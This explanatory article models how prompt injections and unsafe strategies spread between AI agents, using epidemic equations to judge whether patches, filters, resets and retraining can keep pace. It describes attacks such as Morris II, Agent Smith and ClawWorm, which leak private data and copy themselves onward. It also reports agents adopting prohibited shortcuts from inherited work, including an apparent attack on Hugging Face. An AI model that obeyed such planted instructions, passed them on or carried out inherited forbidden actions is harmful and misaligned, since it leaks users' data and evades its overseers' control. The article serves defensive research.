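# Can patching outrun a compromise spreading between AI agents?

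## What spreads between AI agents and what defenders can change

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like send email, edit files, browse the web or run code, usually with a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents, so some of the text they read was written by other agents. If a message can take over one agent and get that agent to pass it on, it can reach many agents. Defenders then have to find the problem, build a fix and deliver it while the message is still spreading.

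Email is the simplest case. Someone emails a person whose AI assistant drafts replies, and includes an instruction for the assistant below some ordinary pleasantries. The assistant files the message in its searchable archive, like every other message. Two days later, a colleague writes about a related matter. The assistant searches the archive for background, finds the first message and a few others, and passes them all to the language model, which follows the instruction. The resulting draft answers the colleague but also includes private details from other emails and a copy of the instruction. The colleague's own assistant then files that reply, so the instruction is now in a second archive.

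Security researchers use the term prompt injection for instructions like the one in that email, which are hidden in content an agent reads and divert it from its user's task. The attack works because the model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the retrieved email as one run of text, with no hard boundary between instructions to follow and content to read. In Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*, Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys compared it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a text box. The cause is similar, but programmers know how to separate commands from data in a database query, and nobody has a comparably reliable way to do it for a language model. OpenAI still calls prompt injection "an open challenge" and lists calendar invites, shared documents and arbitrary web pages among the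 places an instruction can hide.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its training or safeguards should prevent. Attackers often put one inside an injection, since the model might otherwise refuse.

The first step of the email chain has already worked against a real product. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that researchers at the security firm Radware emailed themselves hidden instructions, and an OpenAI agent obeyed them. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September 2025, and the researchers found no evidence that attackers had used it.

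A compromise is a state in which an agent pursues an attacker's instruction or an unsafe strategy taken from another agent. What can remove it depends heavily on where it is stored. A model's weights are the trained numbers that define it. Many agents may run on the same weights, and reading a malicious email doesn't change those weights. A compromise that arrives by message is stored in the agent's context, which is the text the model is working from at a given moment, and in its memory, which is whatever the agent keeps between tasks, such as archives, notes and saved files. One agent can therefore be compromised while another running on the same weights is clean.

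### Prompts, strategies and software

A self-replicating prompt is an injection that also makes the agent copy the injection into its output, where other agents can read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on prompt injection, noted that prompts could act as worms and mocked up an email version. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, March 2024) presented the first working example, the chain described above, and named it Morris II after the worm that spread across the Internet in 1988. The researchers ran it only against an email assistant they had built themselves.

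The first tests used 50 emails from one author's account and showed a trade-off. When Google's Gemini Pro was given between 5 and 15 archived emails per reply, it copied the prompt and leaked data every time, but the poisoned email came up in only 5–10% of searches. With 35 to 50 emails, the poisoned one came up far more often, but the model did what the attacker wanted at most 30% of the time. The worm spread best between these two ranges, reaching a new host once in every two to five emails received.

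A revised version used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose mail is public. Roughly one in five emails that the assistant wrote as a reply or expanded from a user's draft carried a working copy of the prompt. Cohen and colleagues also passed the prompt down a line of 20 mailboxes. Once a search had retrieved it, the prompt both copied itself and stole data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop, but only 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth. The published version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), put the rate of spread at 20 new clients for each compromised client within the first one to three days.

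Those two rates roughly agree. If one email in five produces a working copy, compromising 20 new clients takes about a hundred emails, which is a heavy but possible load for three days. This calculation assumes that every copy reaches someone whose assistant is vulnerable and not yet compromised, and real address books will soon run out of such people. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that even a "zero click" attack, in which the recipient need not open anything, works only if the application automatically indexes, retrieves and processes the message. Morris II established that such a worm is feasible but did not show one spreading on public email.

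In October 2024, Lee and Tiwari (2024) extended the idea from mailboxes to agents that communicate directly. Their attack, Prompt Infection, passed from model to model inside multi-agent systems, including simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. Agent Smith, an attack from the same year, spread in a similar way through a doctored image. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) crossed between different agent frameworks through files that persist on disk. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found self-replicating injections in simulated environments, where agents copied them into their own emails and files. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation.

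An unsafe strategy can spread without an attacker. One agent, stuck on a legitimate task, finds a prohibited shortcut, such as fetching the restricted answers instead of solving the problem, and other agents read about it and adopt it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often models invent such a strategy and how often they adopt one, testing four models on 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, the models took a prohibited action in 0–5% of runs. When they inherited half-finished work that was already heading for the prohibited action and were given only a prompt to continue, they carried it out in 40–95% of runs. Direct malicious requests worked less often. One DeepSeek model complied with 40% of them but went along with 85% of the inherited tasks.

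The adoption figures are more reliable than the invention figures. Each model ran each scenario once, and zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%. The inherited fragments also came from a model that the researchers had modified to misbehave, and nothing in the experiment spread beyond a single handover. Still, a bad shortcut can spread even if agents rarely invent one. If an agent invents one once in 10,000 decisions, a fleet that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of producing at least one. Its spread then depends on how readily other agents adopt it. This may have happened in July 2026, when, by Redwood Research's count, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The count alone does not prove contagion, because agents that each arrived at the same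 idea independently would leave a similar trace.

Defenders cannot find an unsafe strategy by searching for fixed wording, because it has none. However, when Wu and colleagues cut the inherited fragments short, one of the models did harm only where the fragment still contained a complete, ready-to-run action (6 of 22 cases, against 0 of 38 without one). They therefore advise that an agent should get fresh authorisation before carrying out any inherited action. This rule is sensible, but they have not yet tested it.

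Malicious software that uses a language model to break into machines is a related problem. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype that runs its own copy of a model on captured computers with suitable graphics chips and works out a separate attack for each new target. Running unattended for a week on a sealed test network, it reached 20.4 machines on average and produced about five generations of copies, or one every day and a half. In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers warned that small models might one day copy themselves onto smart televisions and appliances, as CBS News reported in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

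This software spreads through flaws in machines, so its victims need not be agents. An ordinary worm exploits one flaw or a few, and closing them stops it. That doesn't work against software that looks for a different flaw on each machine. The software also carries its own copy of a model, which the model's developer can't update or switch off. Closing flaws still removes targets, however. The headline of Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, goes further than the evidence, and not every expert in that article was alarmed. Defenders can do more against a self-replicating prompt or a borrowed strategy, because the agents it reaches have operators who can change them.

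### What a defender can change

A patch is any change that makes agents less susceptible, such as a new filter, a new instruction or a retrained model. Defenders can also take other measures, such as stopping the agents or wiping their memories. The table lists the options roughly from fastest to slowest. The order can change with the size of the job, since wiping one agent's memory takes moments but finding every contaminated archive in a large company takes longer.

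| Action | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Halt: a temporary stop to agents' actions or messages | Contact between agents | The compromise in memory, and every agent's susceptibility |
| Filter or classifier | Text on its way in or out | Whatever is already in memory |
| New instructions | The standing text an agent reads with every task | Memory and weights |
| Rollback to an earlier version, or rotation to a different model | The model or its settings | Memory |
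| Reset: clearing context and memory, or restoring a clean copy | The stored compromise | Susceptibility to the next message |
| Retraining | Weights | Memory |

Halting agents gives defenders time but doesn't remove the compromise. Wu and colleagues recommend suspending outbound messages, revoking permission for pending actions and quarantining the affected sessions. These steps reduce the number of agents a compromised one can reach, but they also stop legitimate work. If the agents restart with the same memories and weaknesses, the spread can resume.

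Filters are the quickest way to make agents harder to compromise. Cohen and colleagues built one, the Virtual Donkey, which relies on the fact that a self-replicating prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output. A program can compare the two and flag suspicious overlap without calling the model again. In their main test, the filter caught every worm and raised a false alarm about once in 66 emails. It also held up well against unfamiliar jailbreaks. It did worse on a different person's mailbox, scoring between 0.79 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. A harder problem is that agents often keep an injected goal but reword the instruction when they pass it on, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports, which leaves less repeated text for a filter to detect.

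An operator can easily give every agent new instructions by editing its standing text, without changing the model. Lee and Tiwari tried adding warnings to these instructions, along with tags that mark a message as coming from another agent, and found the tags useful mainly in combination with other safeguards. Changes to the whole system's design can go further. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four such defences together cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, from 31.2% to 4.2% in a system of six agents.

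Rollback helps when a recent update introduced the weakness, and otherwise does little. Rotation helps only if the new model resists the attack better, and the Morris II results suggest that it may not. By the twentieth hop, the prompt still worked about 64% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and nearly always on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so switching from Gemini to Claude would have made an operator more vulnerable to it. Rotation matters most in a monoculture, where most agents run the same model and so share its weaknesses.

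A reset removes the compromise if it covers the right files. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), self-propagating text spread almost entirely through one file that the agent loads into its system prompt, the standing text at the top of its context. Agents that saved the text elsewhere often ignored it when they next ran and did not try to pass it on, so a defender short of time can start with that file. But a reset does not make an agent immune, because if the model is unchanged, the next message it reads can compromise it again.

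Retraining is the slowest of these and addresses the weakness itself. OpenAI trains GPT-Red and a set of defender models at the same time, rewarding GPT-Red for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. Cross reports that OpenAI's stated response to the self-replicating injections is to train future models not to reproduce them. Until those models are released, agents already in use have to rely on other defenses.

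Most of these fixes act on the model or on the text around it, while the compromise usually sits in memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. That claim covers only detection, so a retrained model could still read the old instruction and decline it. If it does not decline, the agent can remain compromised while running fully updated software. The Morris II prompt also did nothing until a later email caused a search to retrieve it, so a week without visible attacks after an update is weak evidence that the archives are clean.

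### The race between spread and repair

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises, and R0 is its value before any defence takes effect. When R is above one, the outbreak grows, and early on the number of compromised agents doubles at a fairly steady interval called the doubling time. When R is below one, each generation is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The defender's response delay is the time from the first compromise until a fix begins to reach agents. The rollout rate is the share of remaining unpatched agents that receive the fix per hour or per day.

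Patching wins if the response delay is shorter than the time the compromise needs to reach an unacceptable share of agents, and if the fix then pushes R below one. A filter that ships within an hour but leaves R at 1.5 only slows the outbreak, while a perfect fix that arrives after 90% of agents are compromised leaves mostly cleanup. What share is unacceptable depends on what the agents can do. A company might tolerate a tenth of its assistants adding advertisements to emails for an afternoon, but would hardly accept one in a thousand being compromised if those agents could move money.

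R, the average number of agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise, also drops when there are no clean agents left, so a falling R doesn't prove that a defence worked. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R was between 1.3 and 2.1 early on and fell below one only as clean agents ran out.

R also depends on how many agents each compromised one contacts, so an outbreak can grow even when the attack success rate is low. As an illustration, suppose the rates from *Beyond Single-Model Injection* applied to every message a compromised agent sent, although the study measured an average over 14 kinds of attack, not success per message. An agent that wrote to 10 others before anyone stopped it would compromise about three of them without the defences. With the defences it would compromise an average of 0.4, and the outbreak would die out. But an agent that wrote to 50 others would compromise two even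 with the defences, and the number of newly compromised agents would double with every generation.

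## Calculating how fast a compromise spreads and how late a fix can come

Epidemiologists model an outbreak by sorting a population into groups and writing equations for how fast people move between them. Computer scientists have used the same equations for malicious software since at least 1991. For AI agents, three groups are enough to start with. Susceptible agents have not been compromised but could be. Compromised agents carry the attack and can pass it on. Recovered agents no longer pass it on and, in the simplest version of the model, cannot be compromised again.

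The contact rate, k, is the number of other agents that a compromised agent reaches per hour. The transmission probability, p, is the chance that one of those contacts compromises a susceptible agent. The recovery rate, γ, is the share of compromised agents that stop spreading the attack per hour, either because someone resets or isolates them or because they drop the instruction themselves. An agent stays compromised for 1/γ hours on average, so if γ is 0.125 per hour, the average is eight hours.

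Let c be the compromised share of all agents and s the susceptible share. Each compromised agent makes kp potentially successful attempts per hour, but an attempt adds a new case only if it lands on a susceptible agent. The compromised share therefore changes at this rate:

dc/dt = kp·c·s − γc

At the start almost every agent is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the outbreak grows at the rate r = kp − γ. The reproduction number, R0 = kp/γ, is the number of successful attempts per hour (kp) multiplied by the hours available to make them (1/γ). The doubling time is ln 2/r, or about 0.693/r.

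Suppose a compromised agent writes to 10 others an hour, 5% of those messages compromise the recipient, and the agent stays compromised for eight hours. It compromises an average of 0.5 agents an hour, so R0 is 4, and the outbreak doubles every 1.8 hours. If it instead writes to 10 others a day and stays compromised for eight days, R0 is still 4, but doubling takes almost two days.

Defenders can therefore use R0 to work out whether an outbreak will grow and how much protection would stop it. With an R0 of 4, the outbreak shrinks only if fewer than a quarter of each compromised agent's contacts are susceptible, so a perfect patch has to cover more than 75% of agents (in general, more than 1 − 1/R0). To work out how late the patch can come, defenders also need the doubling time, which depends on when new cases happen as well as how many there are.

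The doubling time of the email worm Morris II depends heavily on when each compromised client passes it on. At the fastest published rate, each compromised client compromises 20 others within a day. If every client passed the worm on at the end of the day, the number of compromised clients would multiply by 21 each day and double every 5.5 hours. If clients sent the messages evenly through the day and each new client started sending at once, the number would double every 50 minutes. The worm's wait in the archive makes the slower figure more plausible, but the published rate alone isn't enough to determine the doubling time.

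*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* splits R0 into five factors that defenders can change separately: how often a compromised agent makes contact, how long it stays active, and the chances that its message arrives, that it works, and that it survives in the recipient's memory. R0 is the product of these factors, so halving any one halves R0. For example, cutting off messages lowers the contact rate, and revoking a compromised agent's credentials shortens the time it stays active.

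Most of these factors have not been measured for agents in real use. Wu and colleagues, who build a similar model for unsafe strategies, warn that nobody can calculate R0 from a benchmark of single handovers, because the contact and recovery rates depend on the deployment. Their model also adds a group of exposed agents, which have received the unsafe text but not yet acted on it, and lets recovered agents become susceptible again after a reset.

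### Agent Smith

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of model on up to a million simulated agents. Most used LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text. Each agent had an invented personality, a short chat history and an album of recent images, usually ten.

In every round, a program randomly divided the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner searched its album for an image and asked about it. The answerer replied and saved the image to its own album. The attack was a doctored image that the search nearly always picked and that made both agents produce a harmful sentence chosen by the attacker. It could spread only from questioner to answerer.

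Let c be the share of agents carrying the image. Let β be the chance that a carrier asking a question passes the image to a clean answerer, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it during a round. Random pairing matches a carrier with a clean answerer in c(1−c) of the chats, and there are half as many chats as agents. This gives the paper's central equation:

dc/dt = βc(1−c)/2 − γc

When c is tiny, the growth rate is β/2 − γ, so the outbreak grows only if β is greater than 2γ. This is the R0 = 1 threshold again, because a carrier asks the question in half of its rounds, which makes R0 equal to β/(2γ).

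When β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however many there were at the start. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, that is 75%. When β is 2γ or less, the share falls to zero. Gu and colleagues therefore proposed testing a defence by whether it lowers β or raises γ until β is no more than 2γ, since the outbreak must then eventually die out. They left open how to build such a defence.

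In the simulation, carriers recovered when newer images pushed the doctored one out of a full album, so a shorter album meant faster recovery. With one version of the doctored image, 90% of the 256 agents were misbehaving by about round 17 when albums held ten images, and by about round 23 when they held two. The shorter album slowed the attack but did not bring it below the threshold.

The time needed to reach a given share of agents grows with the logarithm of the population, so making the population a thousand times larger adds very little time. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with perfect transmission and no recovery, a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than a million. That figure comes from the smooth equation above, which treats chatting as continuous. In actual rounds, the number of carriers grows by about half each time, because only half of them are asking questions,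 so a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds.

In the paper's main result, the image reached nearly all of one million agents in 27 to 31 rounds, but the researchers had put it into 1,024 albums at the start to save on computing. Starting from one randomly chosen agent, as the caption to the paper's opening figure describes, would have taken about 17 rounds more. The smaller runs did start from one agent, and in those with 256 agents, 90% were misbehaving after 16 to 19 rounds.

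In the large run, about 96% of the agents were producing the harmful sentence at round 22. Applying the equation round by round from one carrier in 1,024, with β at 1 and γ at 0, gives almost exactly the same figure. The researchers' program paired agents at random, as the equation assumes, so the match shows that the image passed between these agents almost without fail. It is not evidence that agents in ordinary use mix at random.

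Other features of the experiment also favoured the attack. LLaVA-1.5 was weak even by the standards of 2024, and crafting the image required access to the model's weights. The researchers also tried ordinary injections, written into an image or into the chat history, but these compromised no agents. When they allowed only subtler changes to the image, it sometimes kept circulating but the agents stopped repeating the exact harmful sentence, although many still said something close to it. The million-agent run tested only one harmful sentence. It also took eight graphics processors nearly a month, so its rounds can't be used to estimate how many minutes or hours a compromise would take to spread.

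Defences have improved since then. One approach circulates a "cure" image that is even more contagious than the harmful one, but it leaves all the agents talking about the same picture. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026), each agent privately simulates its next few chats under several different personalities. These simulations vary when the agent is clean, so if they keep settling on the same image and the same meaning, the agent searches its album for the image responsible and deletes it. In the same kind of artificial chat, this cut the largest share of agents ever compromised from over 95% to below 5.47%.

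The steady level in Agent Smith's equation matters whenever cleaned agents can be compromised again. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an outbreak in which, each cycle, every compromised agent contacts five others and operators clean 5% of the compromised agents without making them immune. With the success rates from the paper's attack experiments, R0 is between 21 and 32, and the outbreak settles with about 95–97% of agents compromised.

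The paper concludes that more frequent cleanup cannot contain such a worm on its own. Cleanup alone would work in the paper's equations only if operators cleaned between two-thirds and four-fifths of all compromised agents every cycle, which is hard to imagine doing by hand. These results are projections, and nobody has observed such an outbreak.

### How long defenders have

The doubling time gives a simple estimate of how late a fix can arrive. An outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 2 agents after one doubling, 4 after two, and 2ⁿ after n. If defenders can tolerate a share f of N agents being compromised, the outbreak reaches that limit after log₂(fN) doublings. Multiplying this number by the doubling time gives the latest time a fix can arrive, counted from the start of the outbreak.

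If the limit is 1% of a million agents, a compromise that starts with one agent reaches it after 13.3 doublings, at 10,000 compromised agents. The table shows how long that takes at three speeds, with a few other limits for comparison. The fastest speed is of the same order of magnitude as that of Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours in July 2001.

| Limit | Doublings | Doubling every 37 minutes | Doubling every 4 hours | Doubling every day |
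|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of a million agents | 10.0 | 6 hours | 40 hours | 10 days |
| 1% of a million agents | 13.3 | 8 hours | 53 hours | 13 days |
| 10% of a million agents | 16.6 | 10 hours | 66 hours | 17 days |
| 1% of a billion agents | 23.3 | 14 hours | 93 hours | 23 days |

Accepting ten times as much damage allows a fix to come only 3.3 doubling times later. Slowing the outbreak helps far more, because every delay in the table doubles when the doubling time does. A limit on how many messages an agent can send may therefore be worth having even if it leaves R above one. If the number of compromised agents doubles every four hours, a team that takes 57 hours instead of 53 to deploy a fix faces 20,000 compromised agents instead of 10,000.

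The permitted delay is counted from the first compromise, which defenders are unlikely to see. If they notice only when 100 agents are compromised, 6.6 of the 13.3 doublings have already passed. The remaining 6.7 doublings, at four hours each, leave them about 27 hours to understand the attack, build a fix and start delivering it.

Detecting a compromise sooner requires monitoring many agents. Shakkottai and Srikant's *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* examines a worm like Code Red, using an estimate of 1.8 new infections per infected machine per hour. Such a worm reaches a large share of 360,000 machines in about seven hours. The paper calculates that defenders would have to monitor about 28,000 of those machines to detect the worm reliably within 1.4 hours.

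Simulations of the same worm offer a check on the permitted-delay formula. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues examined how quickly defenders would have to react to keep infections below 1% over 24 hours, assuming that every machine on the Internet took part in the defence. At the speed they gave the worm, the number of infected machines initially doubled about every 14 minutes.

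Moore and colleagues compared two defences. One was a content filter, which recognises the worm itself, so a single update blocks it everywhere. That update had to arrive in under two hours. The formula gives 2.7 hours for the same case because it describes an average outbreak, whereas Moore and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold in 95% of outbreaks, including unusually fast ones.

The other defence was a blacklist, which blocks each infected machine separately once someone has identified it. The blacklist had to block each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine passed the infection on about every 20 minutes, so a machine blocked sooner than that infected fewer than one other on average.

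The same distinction applies to agents. A filter that catches a malicious message has to be deployed before the outbreak gets too large. Isolating compromised agents one at a time works only if the operator catches each one quickly enough to push R below one, no matter how early in the outbreak the operator starts.

### When a fix reaches agents gradually

The permitted delay holds only if the fix reaches every agent at once. In practice, some operators update immediately and others much later, and the compromise keeps spreading among agents that do not yet have the fix. The following illustrative derivation assumes that agents mix at random, only a small share of them are compromised, the fix both cures compromised agents and protects all patched agents from later compromise, and nothing else cures agents.

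Let μ be the rollout rate, the share of remaining unpatched agents that receive the fix per hour. After t hours, the unpatched share is e^(−μt). A compromised agent originally produced new cases at the rate r, but now only its unpatched contacts are vulnerable, so the rate falls to r·e^(−μt). Meanwhile the fix cures compromised agents at the rate μ. The number of compromised agents therefore grows at the rate r·e^(−μt) − μ, which reaches zero when the unpatched share has fallen to μ/r. Adding up the growth until that moment shows how many times larger the outbreak gets after the rollout begins:

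exp(r/μ − 1 − ln(r/μ))

The ratio r/μ equals the time the fix takes to reach half of all agents divided by the outbreak's doubling time. If the outbreak doubles every four hours and the fix takes 20 hours to reach half the agents, the ratio is 5.

| r/μ | Share of agents patched when the number compromised starts to fall | Growth after the rollout begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 67% | 2.5 times |
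| 5 | 80% | 11 times |
| 10 | 90% | about 800 times |

These figures count only agents that are compromised at the same time. If we also count those that the fix has already cured, the total grows about 29 times when the ratio is 5 and about 2,200 times when it is 10.

A slow rollout uses up most of the permitted delay. In the earlier example of a million agents, with a limit of 10,000 compromised at once and a four-hour doubling time, a fix that reached every agent at once could arrive as late as 53 hours into the outbreak. If the fix takes 20 hours to reach half the agents, the outbreak will grow elevenfold during the rollout, so the rollout has to begin by hour 39, when about 900 agents are compromised. If it takes 40 hours to reach half, the rollout has to begin by about hour 14, when only a dozen agents are compromised and few defenders would have noticed anything.

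The result is worse if the patch protects clean agents but leaves the old instruction working in compromised ones. Compromised agents then keep sending messages until they have no unpatched contacts left, and the outbreak grows by a factor of exp(r/μ), which is about 150 when r/μ is 5 and 22,000 when it is 10. An update that also clears memory is therefore worth some extra delay, though how much depends on how long the clearing takes.

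In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) showed the same exponential pattern for Internet worms. The number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially in the ratio of infection rate to patch rate. They concluded that automatic patching was feasible as long as something limited how fast infected machines could scan for new victims.

A steady rollout rate may be optimistic, because it assumes that the fix reaches the most agents per hour at the beginning, when the most are waiting. A fixed set of servers has a fixed capacity, so agents may have to queue. Shakkottai and Srikant modelled such a queue for the Code Red worm, starting with 25 infected machines and the patch already available. In their model, the number of infected machines still climbed to about 230,000 of the 360,000, peaking after about seven and a half hours, and the servers needed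 roughly 25 hours to clear the worm. An operator whose agents all pass through one central filter avoids this queue, because a single change covers them all.

Shakkottai and Srikant's alternative was to let patched machines pass the patch to others, so that it spread the way the worm did. Infections peaked at about 110,000 when the patch spread as fast as the worm, and at about 1,800 when it spread twice as fast. In the faster case, the worm was gone in a little over five hours. Agent Smith's cure image works on the same principle. This is awkward for agents that read text, because an agent that accepts corrections from other agents is following their instructions, which is how the compromise spreads. The patch would need a signature that the agent's software checks before the model reads the patch, much as Shakkottai and Srikant have each machine verify the patch before installing it.

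### Where the simple model goes wrong

All of these formulas treat agents as interchangeable and assume that any agent can meet any other. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the R = 1 threshold assumes, among other things, that compromised agents act independently, conditions stay stable and clean agents remain plentiful. It adds that real fleets break these assumptions. For instance, agents share servers and credentials, and defenders change their behaviour once they notice an attack. In a population with several model families, R also differs for each pair of families, so a single number can hide a group in which the attack is growing.

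Clustered contacts usually slow an outbreak. An office assistant writes mostly to the same few colleagues, and once their assistants are compromised, further messages to them don't spread the compromise. Growth then falls behind the doubling curve, and in later experiments with agents it was closer to a straight line. The permitted delay is then shorter than necessary. It becomes accurate again, at least for a while, if a message carries the attack into a large group of agents it hasn't reached before.

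Hubs raise R. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security analysis of AI trading systems, gives the example of StockAgent, a simulated market with a forum where every agent reads every post. With 1,000 agents in that forum, an attack that worked on slightly more than one reader in a thousand would push R above one. The paper recommends capping how many agents one message can reach. In a forum like that, a cap could lower R more than a large improvement in the model's resistance would.

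In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments, where assistants passed the attack on through shared files, the attack spread unevenly. In the 30-agent runs, 53% of compromised agents compromised no others, while the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of all transmissions. An average R of between one and two therefore describes hardly any of these agents. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. This suggests checking widely read agents first, since isolating a few of them would have cut off most of the transmission.

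Files also make the timing irregular. One file kept compromising new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of that run's 30 cases. Some transmission chains stalled for more than 20 steps, then resumed when an agent opened an old file. A defender who measured the doubling time during the lull would have wrongly concluded that the outbreak was over. Such files can also reinfect agents after a reset, which the rollout formula leaves out.

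Luck matters most while an outbreak is small. Suppose each compromised agent contacts 10 others and each contact has a 15% chance of success, so that R is 1.5. About one compromised agent in five will compromise no others, and an outbreak that starts with a single agent has a 37% chance of dying out by itself. A defender who sees several small outbreaks die out may wrongly conclude that R is below one.

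The outbreaks that survive tend to be those that spread quickly at first, so they are usually larger than average at any given time. Moore and colleagues simulated a Code Red-like worm and found that the average outbreak had infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but the fastest 5% had infected 80% or more. They based their requirements on the fast outbreaks because a defence designed for the average would fail regularly.

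By starting in several places, an attacker can make the outbreak much less likely to die out by chance. In the example above, the chance that all of ten separate starting points die out is about one in 20,000. More starting points also shorten the permitted delay, because the outbreak skips its first doublings. If it begins with m agents, it reaches the limit after log₂(fN/m) doublings. Someone who emails the same hidden instruction to many people and compromises 1,000 of their assistants on the first day skips about ten doublings. If the limit is 1% of a million agents and the compromise doubles every four hours, defenders then have 13 hours instead of 53.

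## Measuring spread in experiments with AI agents

To apply these formulas to a real attack, a defender needs the contact rate, the recovery rate and the transmission probability p. For AI agents, p combines how often a clean agent adopts an attack it reads with how often a compromised agent copies the attack into its own messages or files. Many experiments measure only one of these rates, and a model can be much better at resisting adoption than copying, or vice versa.

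*Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, comes closest to measuring all of these in one study. It simulated 36 workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people. Each person had a personal assistant running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents. The assistants could not message each other, but they read, wrote and edited files when their users asked, and the users shared those files with each other. To spread, an attack had to arrive in a file, be stored in the memory of the assistant that read it, and reappear in a file that assistant wrote later.

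The researchers tuned the attack separately for four models, using other simulated groups. They then ran every test group twice with each model, starting each run with one poisoned file. They also ran each model once in each of three larger groups, which had 30 people and three poisoned files.

| Model | Agents that adopted the attack after reading a file carrying it | Average share of agents reached, groups of 3–12 | Share of agents reached, groups of 30 | Chance that a chain continues for one more hop |
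|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 60–80% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 77–97% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 90–100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 90–100% | 98% |

The last column corrects for chains that stopped only because the simulation ended, as nearly all of DeepSeek's did. A chain counts as continuing whether the attack spreads to one more agent or ten, so the values in this column are not reproduction numbers.

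### How often agents adopt what they read

GPT-5.6 Luna looks far more resistant in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 2.94% for instructions hidden in content that Luna processed. At that rate, even a compromised agent that copied the attack every time would have to expose an average of 34 others to produce one new case, compared with fewer than two at a 69% success rate.

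Much of the difference probably comes from how the attacks were chosen. OpenAI averaged over many attempts, most of which failed. *Share-Borne* searched until it found an attack that spread, which took 4,002 trial runs and about $200 in calls to Luna. An outbreak consists of copies of a message that has already worked, so its p is the success rate of that message and may be far above the average for all attacks. The same caution applies to newer scores. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of 2.87%, but that figure doesn't show how GPT-6 Sol would handle an attack tuned against it.

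The attacks' goals also differed. Most of the attacks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* planted something fairly harmless, such as a false belief that the user prefers Coca-Cola. With only dangerous goals, such as weakening a security control or sending out private data, the poisoned file compromised at least one Luna agent in 56% of runs instead of 80%. Chains reached a fourth hop in 8% of runs instead of 24%. DeepSeek's results changed much less, and the attack still reached 91% of its agents. An estimate for a damaging attack should start from the figures for dangerous goals.

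The researchers did not test the strongest models available. They began a search against Grok 4.6 but stopped after 571 trial runs because of the cost. At that point, roughly one run in five was reaching a second agent. Luna had looked more resistant at the same stage.

*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the AgentWorm paper, tested adoption on unmodified OpenClaw software. Its 1,800 trials, run on an isolated network, covered four models, three ways of delivering the attack and three harmful payloads. The attack succeeded in 64.5% of trials overall and in 81% of those where it arrived as an add-on from OpenClaw's community marketplace. Some models blocked the harmful step at execution, but the add-on route worked against all four.

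A compromised agent in *ClawWorm* could spend several turns persuading its target, so the contact rate used with these figures should count an agent's conversations, which may be far fewer than the messages it sends. At the average rate, an agent that had such conversations with five clean agents would compromise about three of them.

### Inventing an unsafe strategy and adopting one

Wu and colleagues at Tencent used RogueHandoff-20 to separate the invention of an unsafe strategy from its adoption. The set contains 20 scenarios covering tasks such as software releases, refunds and medical communication. The table shows how often each model carried out the prohibited action.

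| Model | Normal task | Direct malicious request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so the Qwen increase from 90% to 95% is one extra case and means little. The DeepSeek result is stronger because in nine scenarios the model behaved safely when asked directly but did harm when it inherited the work, and the reverse never happened. GPT-5.5 did harm in 4 of 19 direct requests and 10 of 19 inherited tasks. The researchers accessed it through a third-party service and tested it with the history written out as ordinary text.

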